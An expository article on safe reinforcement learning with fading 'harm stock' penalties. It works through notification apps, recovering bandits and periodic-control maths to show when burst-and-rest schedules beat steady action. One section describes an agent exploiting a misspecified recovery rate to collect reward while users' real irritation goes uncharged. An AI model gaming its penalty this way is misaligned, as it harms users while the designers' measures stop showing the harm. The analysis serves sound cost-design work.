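# Bursts of harm between rest periods: when an AI agent exploits an assumption of recovery

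## Harm budgets and the assumption that harm fades

A software assistant can interrupt its user with a question, a reminder or a suggestion. Some interruptions are useful, but all of them take attention, and several in quick succession are annoying. To account for this, a designer can keep an annoyance score. Each interruption raises the score, and the assistant loses points while it is high. Each minute of silence lowers the score, because the designer assumes that the user's irritation is fading.

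Without a penalty like this, the assistant would probably interrupt far too often. *Should I send this notification?* (2022) argues that a phone notification system that considers only the immediate response will always send, because the bad consequences come later, when users learn to ignore the notifications or turn them off. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Notifications* (2022) similarly describes how notifications can increase visits to the site within a few hours but can cause fatigue over a week or longer.

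But if the score falls during silence, the assistant can interrupt six times in five minutes and then keep quiet until the score is back near zero. This may work well if the user has calmed down by then, but if the user is still angry, the assistant has had the benefit of six interruptions and the score no longer reflects the harm they caused.

### Rewards, costs and budgets

The standard vocabulary for such problems comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. At each time step, the agent observes a state s (the time of day, whether the user is typing), takes an action a (interrupt or stay silent) and receives a reward r(s, a), a number that measures how well things went. The agent's policy is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in each state. Training adjusts the policy to increase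 the expected total reward.

To keep harm in check, designers add a second number, the cost c(s, a), and a limit d on how much of it may accumulate. The result is a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP:

maximize E[Σ r(s, a)] subject to E[Σ c(s, a)] ≤ d

The sums run over all time steps, and E is the average over random outcomes. The cost can be anything the designer can count. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) gives the version with several costs, each with its own limit. In *OopsieVerse* (2026), a benchmark for robots that handle objects, the cost is physical damage and d is the damage budget for one run of the task.

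The limit applies to an average, so the harm on a single day can exceed it. Suppose each interruption counts as 1 unit of harm and d is 3 per day. An assistant that flips a coin every morning, and interrupts six times on heads and never on tails, averages 3 per day and meets the budget exactly. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states more generally that a policy can satisfy the budget in expectation and still produce isolated unsafe actions.

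### Why the cost needs a history

A more important difficulty here is that the cost of an action in a CMDP depends only on the current state and the action. Suppose the state is "three o'clock, user typing" and the action is to show a reminder. This could be the first interruption since lunch or the fifth in ten minutes, and if the state does not record which, c(s, a) is the same in both cases. Five reminders then add up to 5c whether the assistant spreads them over a week or shows them all within ten minutes, so the total leaves out any extra harm the fifth does because of the other four.

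Low and Kumar (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints*, name this as a limitation of the CMDP. They trained simulated robots to move fast under limits that depended on the recent past. A walking robot, for example, had to keep its average speed over the last 50 time steps below a threshold. Some agents received a learned summary of the history along with the current state, and others received only the current state. The agents with the summary did better with the walker, with a hopping robot and in one of the car tasks. The others still did decently in almost all tasks, and Low and Kumar's explanation is that the current state can carry indirect information about the past. That seems plausible for a robot, since one that is moving fast now was probably moving fast a moment ago. A user's screen may contain much less information about how many reminders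 came before.

The usual remedy is to add the relevant part of the history to the state. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which deals with limits that must hold at every step, proves that a policy based on the state and the cumulative cost so far can match one based on the full history. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) lists several related methods, including Sauté RL (2022), which adds the remaining safety budget to the state. One running number is enough, provided it captures everything about the past that affects future charges.

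### The harm stock

For harm that fades, the running number is the harm stock, h:

h(t) = ρ·h(t−1) + x(t)

Here x(t) is the amount of harmful action at time t, and ρ, the retention factor, is the share of the stock that remains after one step of rest. A lower ρ means faster recovery. If ρ = 1, nothing fades and h is a running total, while if ρ = 0, nothing carries over from one step to the next. The recovery model is the designer's assumption about how the stock falls during rest. In this equation, the assumption is that a fixed fraction, 1 − ρ, disappears at every step.

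Two quantities make ρ easier to think about. During rest x is zero, so after n steps the stock is ρⁿ times what it was. Setting ρⁿ = 0.5 and taking logarithms gives the half-life:

n = ln(0.5) / ln(ρ)

With ρ = 0.5 the half-life is one step. With ρ = 0.95 it is about 13.5 steps.

The other quantity is the steady level, the value at which the stock settles if the agent does the same amount x at every step. It settles when the loss per step equals the addition, so h = ρ·h + x, and therefore:

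h = x / (1 − ρ)

The stock's steady level is 2x for ρ = 0.5 and 20x for ρ = 0.95, so the same behaviour eventually produces ten times the stock under the slower recovery model. The stock also takes longer to reach that level. Starting from zero, it gets halfway in one half-life. After five steps at ρ = 0.95, it is about 4.5x, less than a quarter of the steady level.

HeartSteps, a phone app that suggests short walks, uses this very equation. *Personalized HeartSteps* (2019) calls the stock "dosage" and treats it as a stand-in for the burden on the user. At each of five decision times a day, the algorithm multiplies the dosage by 0.95 and adds 1 if the app has sent any suggestion since the last one. The half-life is then about 2.7 days. An app that sent something at every opportunity would push the dosage towards 20, and one suggestion a day would keep it around 4. (*Did we personalize?* (2023)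 gives the same equation, with the same 0.95, for the later study with 91 users.)

The study team chose 0.95 by judgement. They tried a range of values on data from an earlier HeartSteps study and found that, when the retention factor was fairly large, dosage significantly affected how much a suggestion changed the step count over the next half hour. This evidence is better than a guess, but it is about walking rather than how fed up people were with their phones.

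### What a designer can get wrong

A designer has to decide how much harm an action adds, how fast that harm fades, and how the accumulated harm translates into a penalty. An error in any one of these can distort the agent's incentives, even if the other two are right.

The simplest choice for x is to count every interruption as 1. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) tested what this count leaves out, using language-model agents that ask customers questions. In their measure, a question counts as 1 unit, plus up to 1 more if it is hard to read and up to 1 more if it is avoidable, for example because the customer has already answered it, so one question can count up to three times as much as another. Human annotators compared conversations with the same number of questions and, excluding ties, agreed with the measure 75% of the time about which had taken more effort.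 The experiments also tested a budget with no recovery, in the form of a cap on questions per task. Caps of one to three questions cut the measured demand on attention by 36–73% and kept 86–94% of the task reward. For short sessions, then, a designer may be able to do without a recovery model.

The fading is harder to get right, because it differs between people, tasks and kinds of harm. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites measurements showing that software developers take 10–15 minutes to recover from an on-screen interruption if they were fixing a bug, and 30–60 minutes if they were working on architecture or security. Suppose the designer sets ρ so that 90% of the harm fades in 15 minutes, but the user is doing work where the same recovery takes an hour. After 15 minutes, the score shows 10% of the harm remaining, while the true figure is 56% if the fading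 follows the same kind of curve.

Some harms do not fade during silence. *StepCountJITAI* (Karine and Marlin, 2024) simulates an activity app user with two separate quantities. Habituation, which makes messages less effective, falls by 10% with each step of silence under the default settings. Disengagement risk, the likelihood that the user abandons the study, does not change during silence. It rises after messages that don't fit the user's situation and falls after other messages. If it passes a threshold, the user leaves and all future reward is zero. A single annoyance score with a single ρ could fit habituation well but predict disengagement badly.

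Designers also fix the recovery model in advance for understandable reasons. In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) simulate a human expert who takes over difficult cases from an AI classifier. Each case adds to the expert's workload, which never falls during a session and resets to zero before the next one, to approximate a night's sleep. They acknowledge that this is a simplification. In *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance*, Liu, Cho and colleagues (2026) present the design for ADAPT, a nine-month trial of activity suggestions due to start in autumn 2026. The design tracks how useful each participant finds the app, as a sign of burden. Each participant's estimate is updated with new surveys and usage data, but the parameters behind it come from an earlier trial and stay fixed,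 because the burden signal is too weak and sparse to refit them for each person. I would not be surprised if this were typical.

The last choice is how to convert the stock, an estimate of accumulated harm, into the penalty the agent receives. The two can change quite differently, as they do in Oralytics, an app that prompts people to brush their teeth. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, compute a fading average of the messages sent over the last 14 decision times (one week). The average runs from 0 (no messages) to 1 (a message every time). The penalty has two parts. The first applies if the average is above 0.5 and the user has been brushing well, and the second applies to all users if the average is above 0.8. Both apply only when the app sends a message. *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement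 Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (2024) gives a penalty of the same form for the trial itself.

If a user has not been brushing well and has received a message at every decision time for a week, the average is 1 and the next message incurs the penalty. After one silent day, which is two decision times, the average is about 0.79 and the next message incurs no penalty, so a drop of about a fifth in the average removes the whole penalty. By contrast, *Adaptive Interventions with User-Defined Goals for Health Behavior Change* (2023) uses a quadratic penalty for notification burden, so doubling the burden quadruples the penalty. The way burden is converted into a penalty strongly affects whether an agent gains by bunching harmful actions together.

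It can be hard to tell from the outside which choice was at fault. In the HeartSteps pilot, one participant who had been receiving many suggestions began to respond less to them around 10 July, but the algorithm's probability of sending did not really start to fall until 16 July. The team concluded that their proxy for delayed harm needed improvement. The delay could mean that the dosage built up too slowly or that the conversion was too weak at the dosage the participant had reached.

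### Real recovery or uncharged damage

Suppose training produces an assistant that interrupts six times at nine o'clock and then stays silent until noon. This is a burst-and-rest schedule, in which harmful actions come in short bursts with pauses between them. A steady schedule with the same average would have one interruption every half hour.

The burst may well be better for the user. A developer who needs 30–60 minutes to get back into an architecture problem would never fully recover under the steady schedule, whereas the burst leaves most of the morning intact. In that case the agent is making sensible use of real recovery. But if the irritation outlasts the score, the agent collects the reward for six interruptions and, once the score has decayed, can do it again at noon while the user is still irritated. The agent's actions and its annoyance scores could be identical in both cases,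 so telling them apart takes evidence about the user that does not come from the score.

The bad case can arise without the agent intending to deceive or knowing that the user is still annoyed. If bursts and rests give a higher total of reward minus charge under the designer's recovery model, training moves the policy towards them. Irritation that appears in neither the state nor the charge cannot counteract this. A planner that solved the equations would arrive at the same schedule without any learning. Low and Kumar observe that wrongly specified rewards are a well-known source of unintended behaviour, and that there is no reason to expect safety costs to be any easier to specify. A wrong ρ is a small error of this kind, which the agent can exploit every time it rests.

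## When bursts and rests score better than steady action

The harm stock fades during steady action as well as during rest, and over a long run recovery can remove exactly the same amount of harm under both schedules. Whether bursts score better therefore depends mainly on how the designer converts the harm stock into lost points.

### One example, four charges

Suppose ρ = 0.5, so that half the harm stock fades at each step, and two assistants do the same amount of harmful action on average. The steady assistant does one unit at every step (x = 1), and its stock settles at 1 / (1 − 0.5) = 2. The bursting assistant does four units in one step (x = 4), rests for three steps and repeats.

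Let H be the bursting assistant's stock just after a burst. Four steps of fading reduce it to H/16, and the next burst adds 4. Once the stock follows the same pattern every cycle, H = H/16 + 4, so H = 4.267. The stock then falls to 2.133, 1.067 and 0.533 before the next burst. The four values, including H, add up to 8, so their average is 2, the same as for the steady assistant.

Suppose the reward is proportional to x. Both assistants then earn the same, and only the charge can separate them:

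| Charge at each step | Steady schedule, average | Burst-and-rest schedule, average |
|---|---|---|
| Linear: h | 2 | 2 |
| Quadratic: h² | 4 | 6.04 |
| Capped: h, but never more than 2 | 2 | 1.4 |
| Fine: 1 whenever h is above 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

Under the linear charge, bursts and steady action tie for any ρ below 1. Over a repeating cycle, the average stock satisfies average h = ρ · average h + average x, so it equals average x / (1 − ρ) whatever the order of the actions. Feinberg (1992), in *Pulsing Policies for Aggregate Advertising Models*, notes the same property in a classic advertising model, in which advertising builds a stock of goodwill that fades. If the reward is also linear, an agent gains nothing in the long run by bursting.

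The quadratic charge penalizes the burst heavily, and the peak step accounts for three-quarters of the total. The capped charge penalizes it only lightly, because the stock reaches 4.267 but the assistant is charged for only 2. The assistant still gets the full benefit of the low values later in the cycle.

Which assistant is fined less depends on where the designer sets the threshold. At 1.5, the steady assistant is always above the threshold and is fined at every step, while the bursting assistant is fined at two steps in four. At 2.5, the steady assistant is never fined and the bursting one is fined at one step in four. The penalty in Oralytics, the toothbrushing app, also jumps at thresholds, so its effect on timing depends on where a user's average lies relative to them.

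Longer cycles make the savings larger. With eight units every eighth step, the average capped charge falls to 0.99 and the average fine to 0.375. With sixteen units every sixteenth step, they fall to about 0.62 and 0.25. If burst size is unlimited, the agent can bring both arbitrarily close to zero, although the average harm stock is still 2.

### Jensen's inequality

A charge is convex if each extra unit of harm costs at least as much as the one before, and concave if each extra unit costs no more than the one before. The quadratic charge is convex and the capped charge is concave. (A straight line counts as both.) Jensen's inequality relates the average of a convex function f to its value at the average:

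average of f(h) ≥ f(average of h)

The inequality is reversed for a concave function. Both assistants have the same average h, so the left side is the bursting assistant's charge and the right side is the steady assistant's. On its own, therefore, a convex charge never favours bursts and a concave charge never favours steady action.

In a simpler case, the charge is the square of the stock, and the stock alternates between 1 and 3. The stock averages 2, but the charge averages 5 (from 1 and 9), rather than the 4 it would be if the stock stayed at 2. This is because a rise from 2 to 3 adds 5 to the charge, while a fall from 2 to 1 lowers it by only 3.

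A graph of the fine against the stock can show whether alternating between two stock levels brings a lower average fine than staying at their average. Jensen's inequality is not enough here because the fine is neither convex nor concave over its whole range. For example, a straight line on the graph from a stock of 0 (no fine) to a stock of 4 (a fine of 1) has a height of 0.5 at a stock of 2, which is the average fine for spending equal time at 0 and 4. Staying at 2 brings a fine of 1, so alternating brings a lower average fine. In practice, the stock cannot jump from 4 to 0, and the agent has to wait for it to fade.

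Slower recovery smooths out the stock over a cycle of a given length, so the agent needs longer cycles and larger bursts to get the same advantage. With ρ = 0.95, the steady assistant's stock is 20, and the same four-step burst keeps the stock between 18.5 and 21.6. The quadratic charge is 0.3% higher for the burst than for steady action, compared with 51% higher at ρ = 0.5. With a charge capped at the steady level, the burst saves 2.6% instead of 30%.

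### Other reasons to act in bursts

Bursts can instead score better because of the reward. Suppose one reminder achieves little, but several together get the user to finish a form. If the reward is x², the burst earns an average of 4 per step and the steady schedule earns 1. If each unit of quadratic charge subtracts 0.2 points, the burst still scores 2.79 per step and the steady schedule 0.2, even though the charge discourages bursts.

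Diminishing returns favor steady action, but a heavy penalty of the wrong shape can outweigh them. Suppose four units at once earn 3.6 points instead of 4, and the designer uses the capped charge at a rate of 0.1 points per unit. The steady schedule scores 0.80 per step and the burst 0.76. If the designer triples the rate because the assistant is doing too much harm, the burst scores higher, at 0.48 per step against 0.40 for the steady schedule.

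A fixed penalty for each action can also favour bursts. Suppose the assistant loses 5 points each time it acts, whatever the dose, because it must first get the user's attention. The charge is still quadratic, now at one point per unit, and the dose grows with the interval so that the average stays at one unit per step. The penalty and the charge together total 9 points per step if the assistant acts at every step, 6.94 at every second step, 6.81 at every third and 7.29 at every fourth. Acting every third step is best, even though the charge is convex.

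A cost incurred only when the agent restarts after a pause would have the opposite effect, because a steady agent never restarts. *Advertising Cost Interactions and the Optimality of Pulsing* studies both kinds of cost together in a one-state advertising model. It proves that the interaction of fixed costs and pulsing costs makes pulsing optimal under a condition it describes as reasonable.

In some models, pauses raise the value of the next action. *Planning Media Schedules in the Presence of Dynamic Advertising Quality* describes advertisements that wear out with use and seem fresh again once viewers have forgotten the details. Pulsing can then beat continuous advertising even if the response to advertising is concave. The same idea appears in recovering bandits, a family of decision problems in which an option regains value while the agent leaves it alone. Competition can also favor pulsing.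 In *Periodic Advertising Pulsing in a Competitive Market*, pulsing is optimal for two competing firms despite diminishing returns, and the better the firms retain their market share, the less often they advertise. Both results are consistent with Jensen's inequality because each model includes more than a single stock and a single curve.

Budgets that limit an average don't depend on timing, so they allow bursts without rewarding them. In the four-step example, both schedules meet a limit of one unit of harmful action per step on average, and both meet a limit of 2 on the average harm stock. The agent will then choose whichever schedule earns even slightly more reward.

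An agent may even need to alternate between modes to make full use of such a budget. Suppose a quiet mode earns nothing and does no harm, a moderate mode earns 4 with an average harm stock of 2, and an intense mode earns 10 with an average harm stock of 4. If the budget is 2, staying in the moderate mode earns 4, but splitting time equally between the intense and quiet modes earns an average of 5. *Planar Infinite-Horizon Optimal Control Problems with Weighted Average Cost and Constraints* (2013) generalizes this, proving that a system with two state variables and m limits on averages has an optimal solution that is steady, is periodic, or cycles among at most m + 1 steady or periodic solutions.

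Deadlines also matter, because an action near the end of an episode incurs less than its full charge if the episode ends before the harm has faded. At ρ = 0.5, one unit of harmful action incurs a total linear charge of 2 if the episode goes on long enough, but only 1 if it comes at the last step. *Spread, Then Target, and Advertise in Waves* (Eshghi, Preciado and colleagues, 2017) studies a campaign with a finite budget whose success depends on people's opinions on a fixed date, such as election day. For a broad family of objectives, the best plan uses each advertising channel either at full strength or not at all. The campaign advertises in waves and lets the effects spread through the social network in between. The waves need not repeat regularly, and the model behind them has linear dynamics, in which people move towards their neighbours' opinions.

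### When periodic action beats constant action

Control theorists have studied the same comparison in water treatment. In a chemostat, a tank through which polluted water flows continuously, micro-organisms consume the pollutant. The operator can vary the flow but has to treat a given quantity of water over each period. This is an integral constraint, which fixes the average flow over the period but not its timing. In *Improvement of performances of the chemostat used for continuous biological water treatment*, Bayen, Rapaport and Tani (2020) asked when a varying flow leaves less pollution on average than a constant flow.

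Their main argument carries over to harm. In continuous time, let the stock change at the rate

dh/dt = x − R(h)

where R(h) is the speed at which harm disappears when the stock is h. The four-step example corresponds to a straight line, R(h) = k·h, so that twice the harm disappears twice as fast.

Over a complete cycle the stock returns to where it began, so the harm that goes in must equal the harm that disappears, and the average of x equals the average of R(h). Let h* be the level that a steady schedule with the same average input would hold, so that R(h*) also equals the average of x. Now suppose R is increasing and strictly convex. If h varies, Jensen's inequality gives

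R(average h) < average of R(h) = R(h*)

and, because R is increasing, the average stock is below h*. Bursts then lower the average harm itself, and they win even under a linear charge. If R is concave and increasing, the inequality reverses and bursts leave more harm on average. The chemostat equation has an extra factor, but Bayen and colleagues show that the average flow equals the average growth rate of the micro-organisms over a cycle, and the rest of the proof is the same.

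So the tie under the linear charge depends on recovery being proportional to harm, which a designer assumes by treating ρ as constant. But a very irritated user might calm down especially fast, which would make R convex. The user might also have a limited capacity to recover, which would make R level off.

In the chemostat, whether varying the flow works better than keeping it constant depends on how growth responds to the pollutant concentration. No varying flow beats a constant one under the Monod growth curve, which is concave and levels off, but every varying flow does under the Contois curve with suitable parameters. The Hill curve is convex at low concentrations and concave at high ones, so varying the flow can help if a constant flow would keep the concentration in the tank low, but not if it would keep it high enough.

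The general theorem, from *Optimal periodic control for scalar dynamics under integral constraint on the input* by the same three authors, allows the charge to be curved as well. Each level of charge has a constant input that would hold the system there. If this input is an increasing and strictly convex function of the charge, every non-constant periodic schedule has a lower average charge than the constant schedule with the same average input. For a harm stock with proportional recovery, this condition means that the charge must be a strictly increasing and strictly concave function of the stock. If the charge is √h, for example, holding it at c takes an input of k·c², which is convex in c.

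The theorem assumes a single state variable, no randomness, an input that enters linearly and stays between fixed limits, and a charge that rises strictly with the state. It does not cover the capped charge, which breaks the last assumption, or the four-step example, which uses discrete steps, but the direct calculation covers both. The theorem also requires the dynamics to stay the same throughout the cycle, which rules out an office day with meetings and a lunch break. *Optimal regulation in a periodic environment* (2025) calls finding the best policy highly nontrivial even when the surroundings vary in a strictly periodic and known way.

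When the convexity condition holds, the best schedule is bang-bang, with the input always at its maximum or minimum and switching up once and down once per period. Bayen and colleagues also solve the reverse problem, in which the operator treats as much water as possible while keeping average pollution at a given level. Bang-bang schedules are optimal there too. The limit on average pollution is close to a designer's budget on average harm, and also to government rules, which usually average the pollutant concentration in released water over a set interval.

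When a growth curve is convex in one part and concave in another, switching between extremes can be worse than steady action. Guilmeau and Rapaport (2022), in *Singular arcs in optimal periodic control problems with scalar dynamics*, simulated an S-shaped growth curve over a period of 20 time units. At the lowest flow they tried, the constant schedule left an average concentration of 0.6, and the bang-bang schedule, which switches between extremes, left 0.462 (lower is better). At the highest flow, the constant schedule left 1.2 and the bang-bang schedule left 1.425, because the swings took the tank well into the concave part of the curve. The best schedule rose to a high level, held it for a while and then dropped. It left 0.428 at the lowest flow and 1.166 at the highest, where it had lost almost all of its advantage over the constant schedule.

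### Bursts without any recovery

Bursts can score better than steady action even when nothing recovers between them. *Periodic optimal control of a plug flow reactor model* (Yevgenieva, Zuyev and colleagues, 2023) studies a chemical reaction in a long tube. Each parcel of fluid travels along the tube without mixing with the others, so what entered earlier has no effect on it. The operator varies the concentration of the reactant at the inlet, between fixed limits and with a fixed average, to leave as little unreacted material as possible at the outlet.

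The best schedule depends on the reaction order n, which describes how the speed of the reaction varies with concentration. If n = 1, the speed is proportional to concentration and every schedule with the same average gives the same result. If n is below 1, the constant schedule is best, provided the inlet concentration never falls too low. If n is above 1, the amount of unreacted material is a concave function of the inlet concentration, and a bang-bang schedule is best.

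For n = 2, with the constants set to 1, a parcel that enters at concentration C leaves at C / (1 + C). A constant inlet concentration of 1 gives an outlet concentration of 0.5. Alternating the inlet between 0.5 and 1.5 for equal times gives outlet concentrations of 0.333 and 0.6, which average 0.467. This average depends only on the share of time at each extreme, not on the number of switches. The equivalent for harm is a stock with ρ = 0. The result requires a constant flow rate, a constant reaction temperature and no mixing.

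### A test for small oscillations

If the reward and the charge are smooth, a designer can look for an incentive to burst without solving for the best schedule. The designer makes the best steady action oscillate slightly and checks whether the average score improves. In *Periodic control*, Bittanti, Fronza and Guardabassi (1973) derived a general condition for such an improvement, now known as the π test, which is applied to each frequency of oscillation separately.

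For a harm stock that fades in proportion to its size at rate k, with charge f(h) and reward r(x) in the same units, the test uses

Π(ω) = f″(h*) / (k² + ω²) − r″(x*)

Here ω is the frequency, x* is the steady action and h* is the stock that goes with it. The second derivatives f″ and r″ are positive where f and r are convex and negative where they are concave. If Π(ω) is negative at some frequency, a small oscillation at that frequency scores better than steady action.

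The divisor k² + ω² comes from the smoothing. If the action oscillates by a small amount ε, the stock oscillates by ε / √(k² + ω²), and the effect of curvature grows with the square of the oscillation. Fast oscillations therefore barely move the stock. If the reward is linear, the sign of Π depends only on the charge, as Jensen's inequality would suggest. If the reward is convex, Π is negative at high enough frequencies, no matter how convex the charge is, because rapid switching brings the extra reward while the stock stays almost level. If both are concave, only slow enough oscillations can score better than steady action, and only if the curvature of the charge, divided by k², is greater in magnitude than that of the reward.

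In systems with several variables, Π(ω) becomes a matrix, and the test is whether any combination of inputs makes it negative. Bernstein and Gilbert published corrections to the test in 1980. A rigorous version requires regularity conditions on the constraints near the steady point, to ensure that the oscillating schedule can meet the constraints exactly. The linearized system must also have no undamped oscillation at the frequency ω. Both requirements are met by a single fading stock with a fixed average input, as long as the steady action is not at one of its limits.

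The test's more serious limitation for a designer is that it examines only small changes to steady action. In the four-step example, the fine is flat near h = 2, so f″ is zero there and, with a linear reward, Π is zero at every frequency. Yet a large burst halves the fine. A negative Π shows that steady action is not optimal, but a positive one does not rule out a better schedule that departs further from steady action.

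### Bursts and evenly spaced doses

An agent can have silent periods without bursting. An assistant that sends one reminder every four steps has spread its reminders as evenly as possible, because it cannot send a quarter of a reminder. At ρ = 0.5, its harm stock cycles through 1.067, 0.533, 0.267 and 0.133, the first example's pattern at a quarter of the size. A burst-and-rest schedule with the same average would send four reminders together every sixteen steps.

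The even spacing has an average quadratic charge of 0.38, compared with 1.33 for the bursts. The bursts incur the fine for exceeding 1.5 at two steps in sixteen, and the even spacing never does. Only the capped charge still favours bursts, at 0.375 compared with 0.5 for the even spacing. The fine for exceeding 1.5 favoured bursts when both schedules did four times as much harm, so a designer who tested it only on a busy assistant would wrongly conclude that it also favours bursts for a quiet one.

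Advertising research makes a related distinction between pulsing, which alternates between high and low spending at a noticeable pace, and chattering, which switches between them infinitely fast. In a standard class of models that Feinberg examines, constant spending is best if the response to spending is concave. Chattering is best if the response is S-shaped and the best level of spending falls in the range where switching helps. Chattering is physically impossible, so its closest practical equivalent is a rapid series of small doses.

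Feinberg then added a smoothing stage, so that spending affected sales only through a quantity that adjusted gradually. Smoothing turns chattering into a constant input, which removes its advantage, but it only partly evens out slower pulses. In his simulations with an S-shaped response and no smoothing, the best chattering policy made a profit of 0.25 and the best constant policy made 0.2098. With light smoothing, pulses of finite length were best, with shorter periods as the smoothing weakened. With heavy smoothing, constant spending appeared to be best. A harm stock smooths an agent's actions in much the same way, so an agent that alternates much faster than the half-life of the harm incurs almost the same charge as a steady one.

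## What planners and learning systems do with a recovering quantity

The schedules compared so far were given in advance, but an optimizer has to find one, either by planning with a model of recovery or by learning from experience.

The simplest setting is the bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses one of several options and receives a reward each time. An option's average reward never changes in the textbook version, but in the recovering bandits mentioned earlier it falls with use and rises again with rest.

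### An option that wears out and recovers

Liu, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues (2021), in *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects*, describe a listener who tires of a song after hearing it repeatedly and enjoys it again after a break. Each option has a satiation level s:

s(t) = ρ · (s(t−1) + u(t−1))

Here u is 1 if the agent used the option at that step and 0 otherwise. Using the option earns b − λ·s(t), where b is the reward from a fresh option and λ is the strength of the satiation effect. Apart from the timing, s behaves like the harm stock. It is what remains of earlier uses just before the next one.

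Suppose b = 3, λ = 3 and ρ = 0.5, and the agent can also rest for a reward of zero, which the model permits. The first use earns 3. If the agent keeps using the option at every step, it then earns 1.5, 0.75, 0.375 and so on towards zero. If it uses the option at every nth step instead, s settles at ρⁿ / (1 − ρⁿ) just before each use:

| Use the option | Satiation before each use | Reward per use | Reward per step |
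|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Every second step | 0.333 | 2 | 1 |
| Every third step | 0.143 | 2.571 | 0.857 |
| Every fourth step | 0.067 | 2.8 | 0.7 |

Resting half the time is the best of these, and evenly spaced uses do better than bursts. Two uses followed by two steps of rest involve as much use as alternating but earn only 0.9 per step. Each pair of uses n steps apart reduces the total reward by λ·ρⁿ, which here is 1.5 for neighbouring uses, 0.75 for uses two steps apart and 0.375 for three. Moving two uses closer together therefore loses more reward than moving another two apart by the same amount gains.

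Whether an agent finds this schedule depends on how far ahead it plans. A greedy agent, which takes whatever earns most right now, never rests, because using the option always earns slightly more than zero. Its total reward never exceeds 6, however long it runs, so its average falls toward zero. An agent that plans two steps at a time starts with two uses in a row, then alternates between resting and using the option, which earns an average of 1 per step. An agent that uses the option with probability p at each step, regardless of the past, averages 3p(1 − p), which is at most 0.75.

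Liu and colleagues also prove a limit on how much an agent can lose by planning only w steps at a time. With the numbers above, the limit is about 6/w per step. It is loose for short plans. At w = 2 it allows a loss of 3 per step, three times what alternating earns, although planning two steps ahead works well here.

Their best-known result is that the greedy choice is optimal over any period when the options are identical and there is no randomness. The agent then cycles through the options in a fixed order, so each one rests while the agent uses the others. With two copies of the option above, the agent alternates between them and earns 2 per step. The theorem does not cover the example with a rest option, because resting and using are not identical options.

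Greedy choice can also fail when the options merely differ. In an example from the same paper, a greedy agent uses the better of two options until the last step, then switches to the other. Switching one step earlier and returning to the better option for the last step gives that option a short rest and earns about ρ more in total.

### Periodic plans and long waits

*Recovering Bandits* (Pike-Burke and Grünewälder, 2019) models rewards that depend only on the time since the last use. For example, someone who has just bought a television has little interest in another, but may become interested again as the set nears the end of its life. Waiting beyond a fixed maximum makes no further difference, so the number of possible situations is finite. Any fixed rule without randomness must eventually return to an earlier situation and repeat the same choices from there, so the best such rule is periodic.

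With a single option, an agent can maximize its average reward per step by always waiting the same number of steps between uses. Let R(d) be the reward from using the option d steps after the previous use. The best wait is the d that maximizes R(d)/d. If the waits vary, the average reward per step is the sum of the rewards divided by the sum of the waits, which cannot exceed the largest R(d)/d among those waits.

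A limit on how often the agent may act can change this. Suppose the option earns 3 after a wait of five steps or more and 1 after any shorter wait, and the agent may act on at most a third of all steps. Acting every third step earns 0.333 per step. Acting twice in a row, then waiting five steps before the next pair, earns 4 every six steps, or 0.667 per step. No schedule can earn more under this limit, so the best plan is now to alternate bursts and rests. This works because the option recovers late, so two three-step waits earn only 1 each, while a short wait and a five-step wait earn 1 and 3.

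Planning is much harder with many options. It is NP-hard, so no known efficient method always finds the best plan. In *Offline Planning and Online Learning under Recovering Rewards*, Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu (2021) consider an agent that can use up to K of N options at each step, such as a live-stream host who picks 50 products out of 500 for each day's sale. They restrict the agent to purely periodic policies, in which each option has its own fixed period, and use powers of two to make the periods fit together. For example, options with periods of 2, 4 and 4 can share a single slot without clashing.

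These simple plans earn a guaranteed share of the optimum, which approaches 100% as K grows, with a gap of order 1/√K. The guarantee holds for any bounded recovery curve that never falls as the wait gets longer. It is weakest when the agent can use only one option per step (K = 1). *Non-Stationary Bandits under Recharging Payoffs* (Papadigenopoulos, Caramanis and Shakkottai, 2022) raises the guarantee for that case from a quarter of the optimum to 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, over a long run. The method first solves an easier version of the problem that ignores clashes between options. In that solution, every option has one fixed wait between uses, except for at most one option that mixes two.

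If the agent does not know the recovery curves, it has to learn them as it goes. Simchi-Levi and colleagues give an algorithm whose total shortfall against their periodic plan grows roughly as N√T over T steps, so the shortfall per step shrinks towards zero. They also point out that the agent can only find out what an option earns after a long rest by leaving it alone for that long, which may waste time. Any learner faces this difficulty.

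All of these models concern lost enjoyment rather than harm, which makes errors easier to correct. If the agent overestimates how fast a listener recovers, the listener enjoys the song less than expected, and the agent's reward falls. An annoyance penalty, by contrast, comes from the designer's equation, so the same error doesn't change it.

### HeartSteps: planning around a burden score

HeartSteps, the walking app whose "dosage" equation appeared earlier, is a practical example of planning with a fading burden score. Its V2 trial recruited people with stage 1 hypertension and was designed to run for 90 days per person. At five decisions a day, the retention factor of 0.95 gives the dosage a half-life of about 2.7 days.

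*Personalized HeartSteps* explains how the dosage affects each decision. The algorithm estimates how much a suggestion would increase the user's step count over the next 30 minutes. It also estimates the future reward that the suggestion would cost by raising the dosage x:

η(x) = δ · [H(x, 0) − H(x, 1)]

H(x, 1) is the expected future reward if the app sends a suggestion, and H(x, 0) is the expected future reward if it does not. The discount factor δ gives later rewards less weight. The algorithm sends the suggestion with the probability that the immediate benefit exceeds η(x). Every night it updates H by solving a small planning problem in which sending affects the future only through the dosage.

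A planner like this could favour pauses, since a pause lowers the dosage and can make later suggestions more effective. But the team also kept the sending probability between 0.1 and 0.8, so that the algorithm would continue to learn and researchers could analyse the data afterwards. (*Did we personalize?* gives the lower limit as 0.2.)

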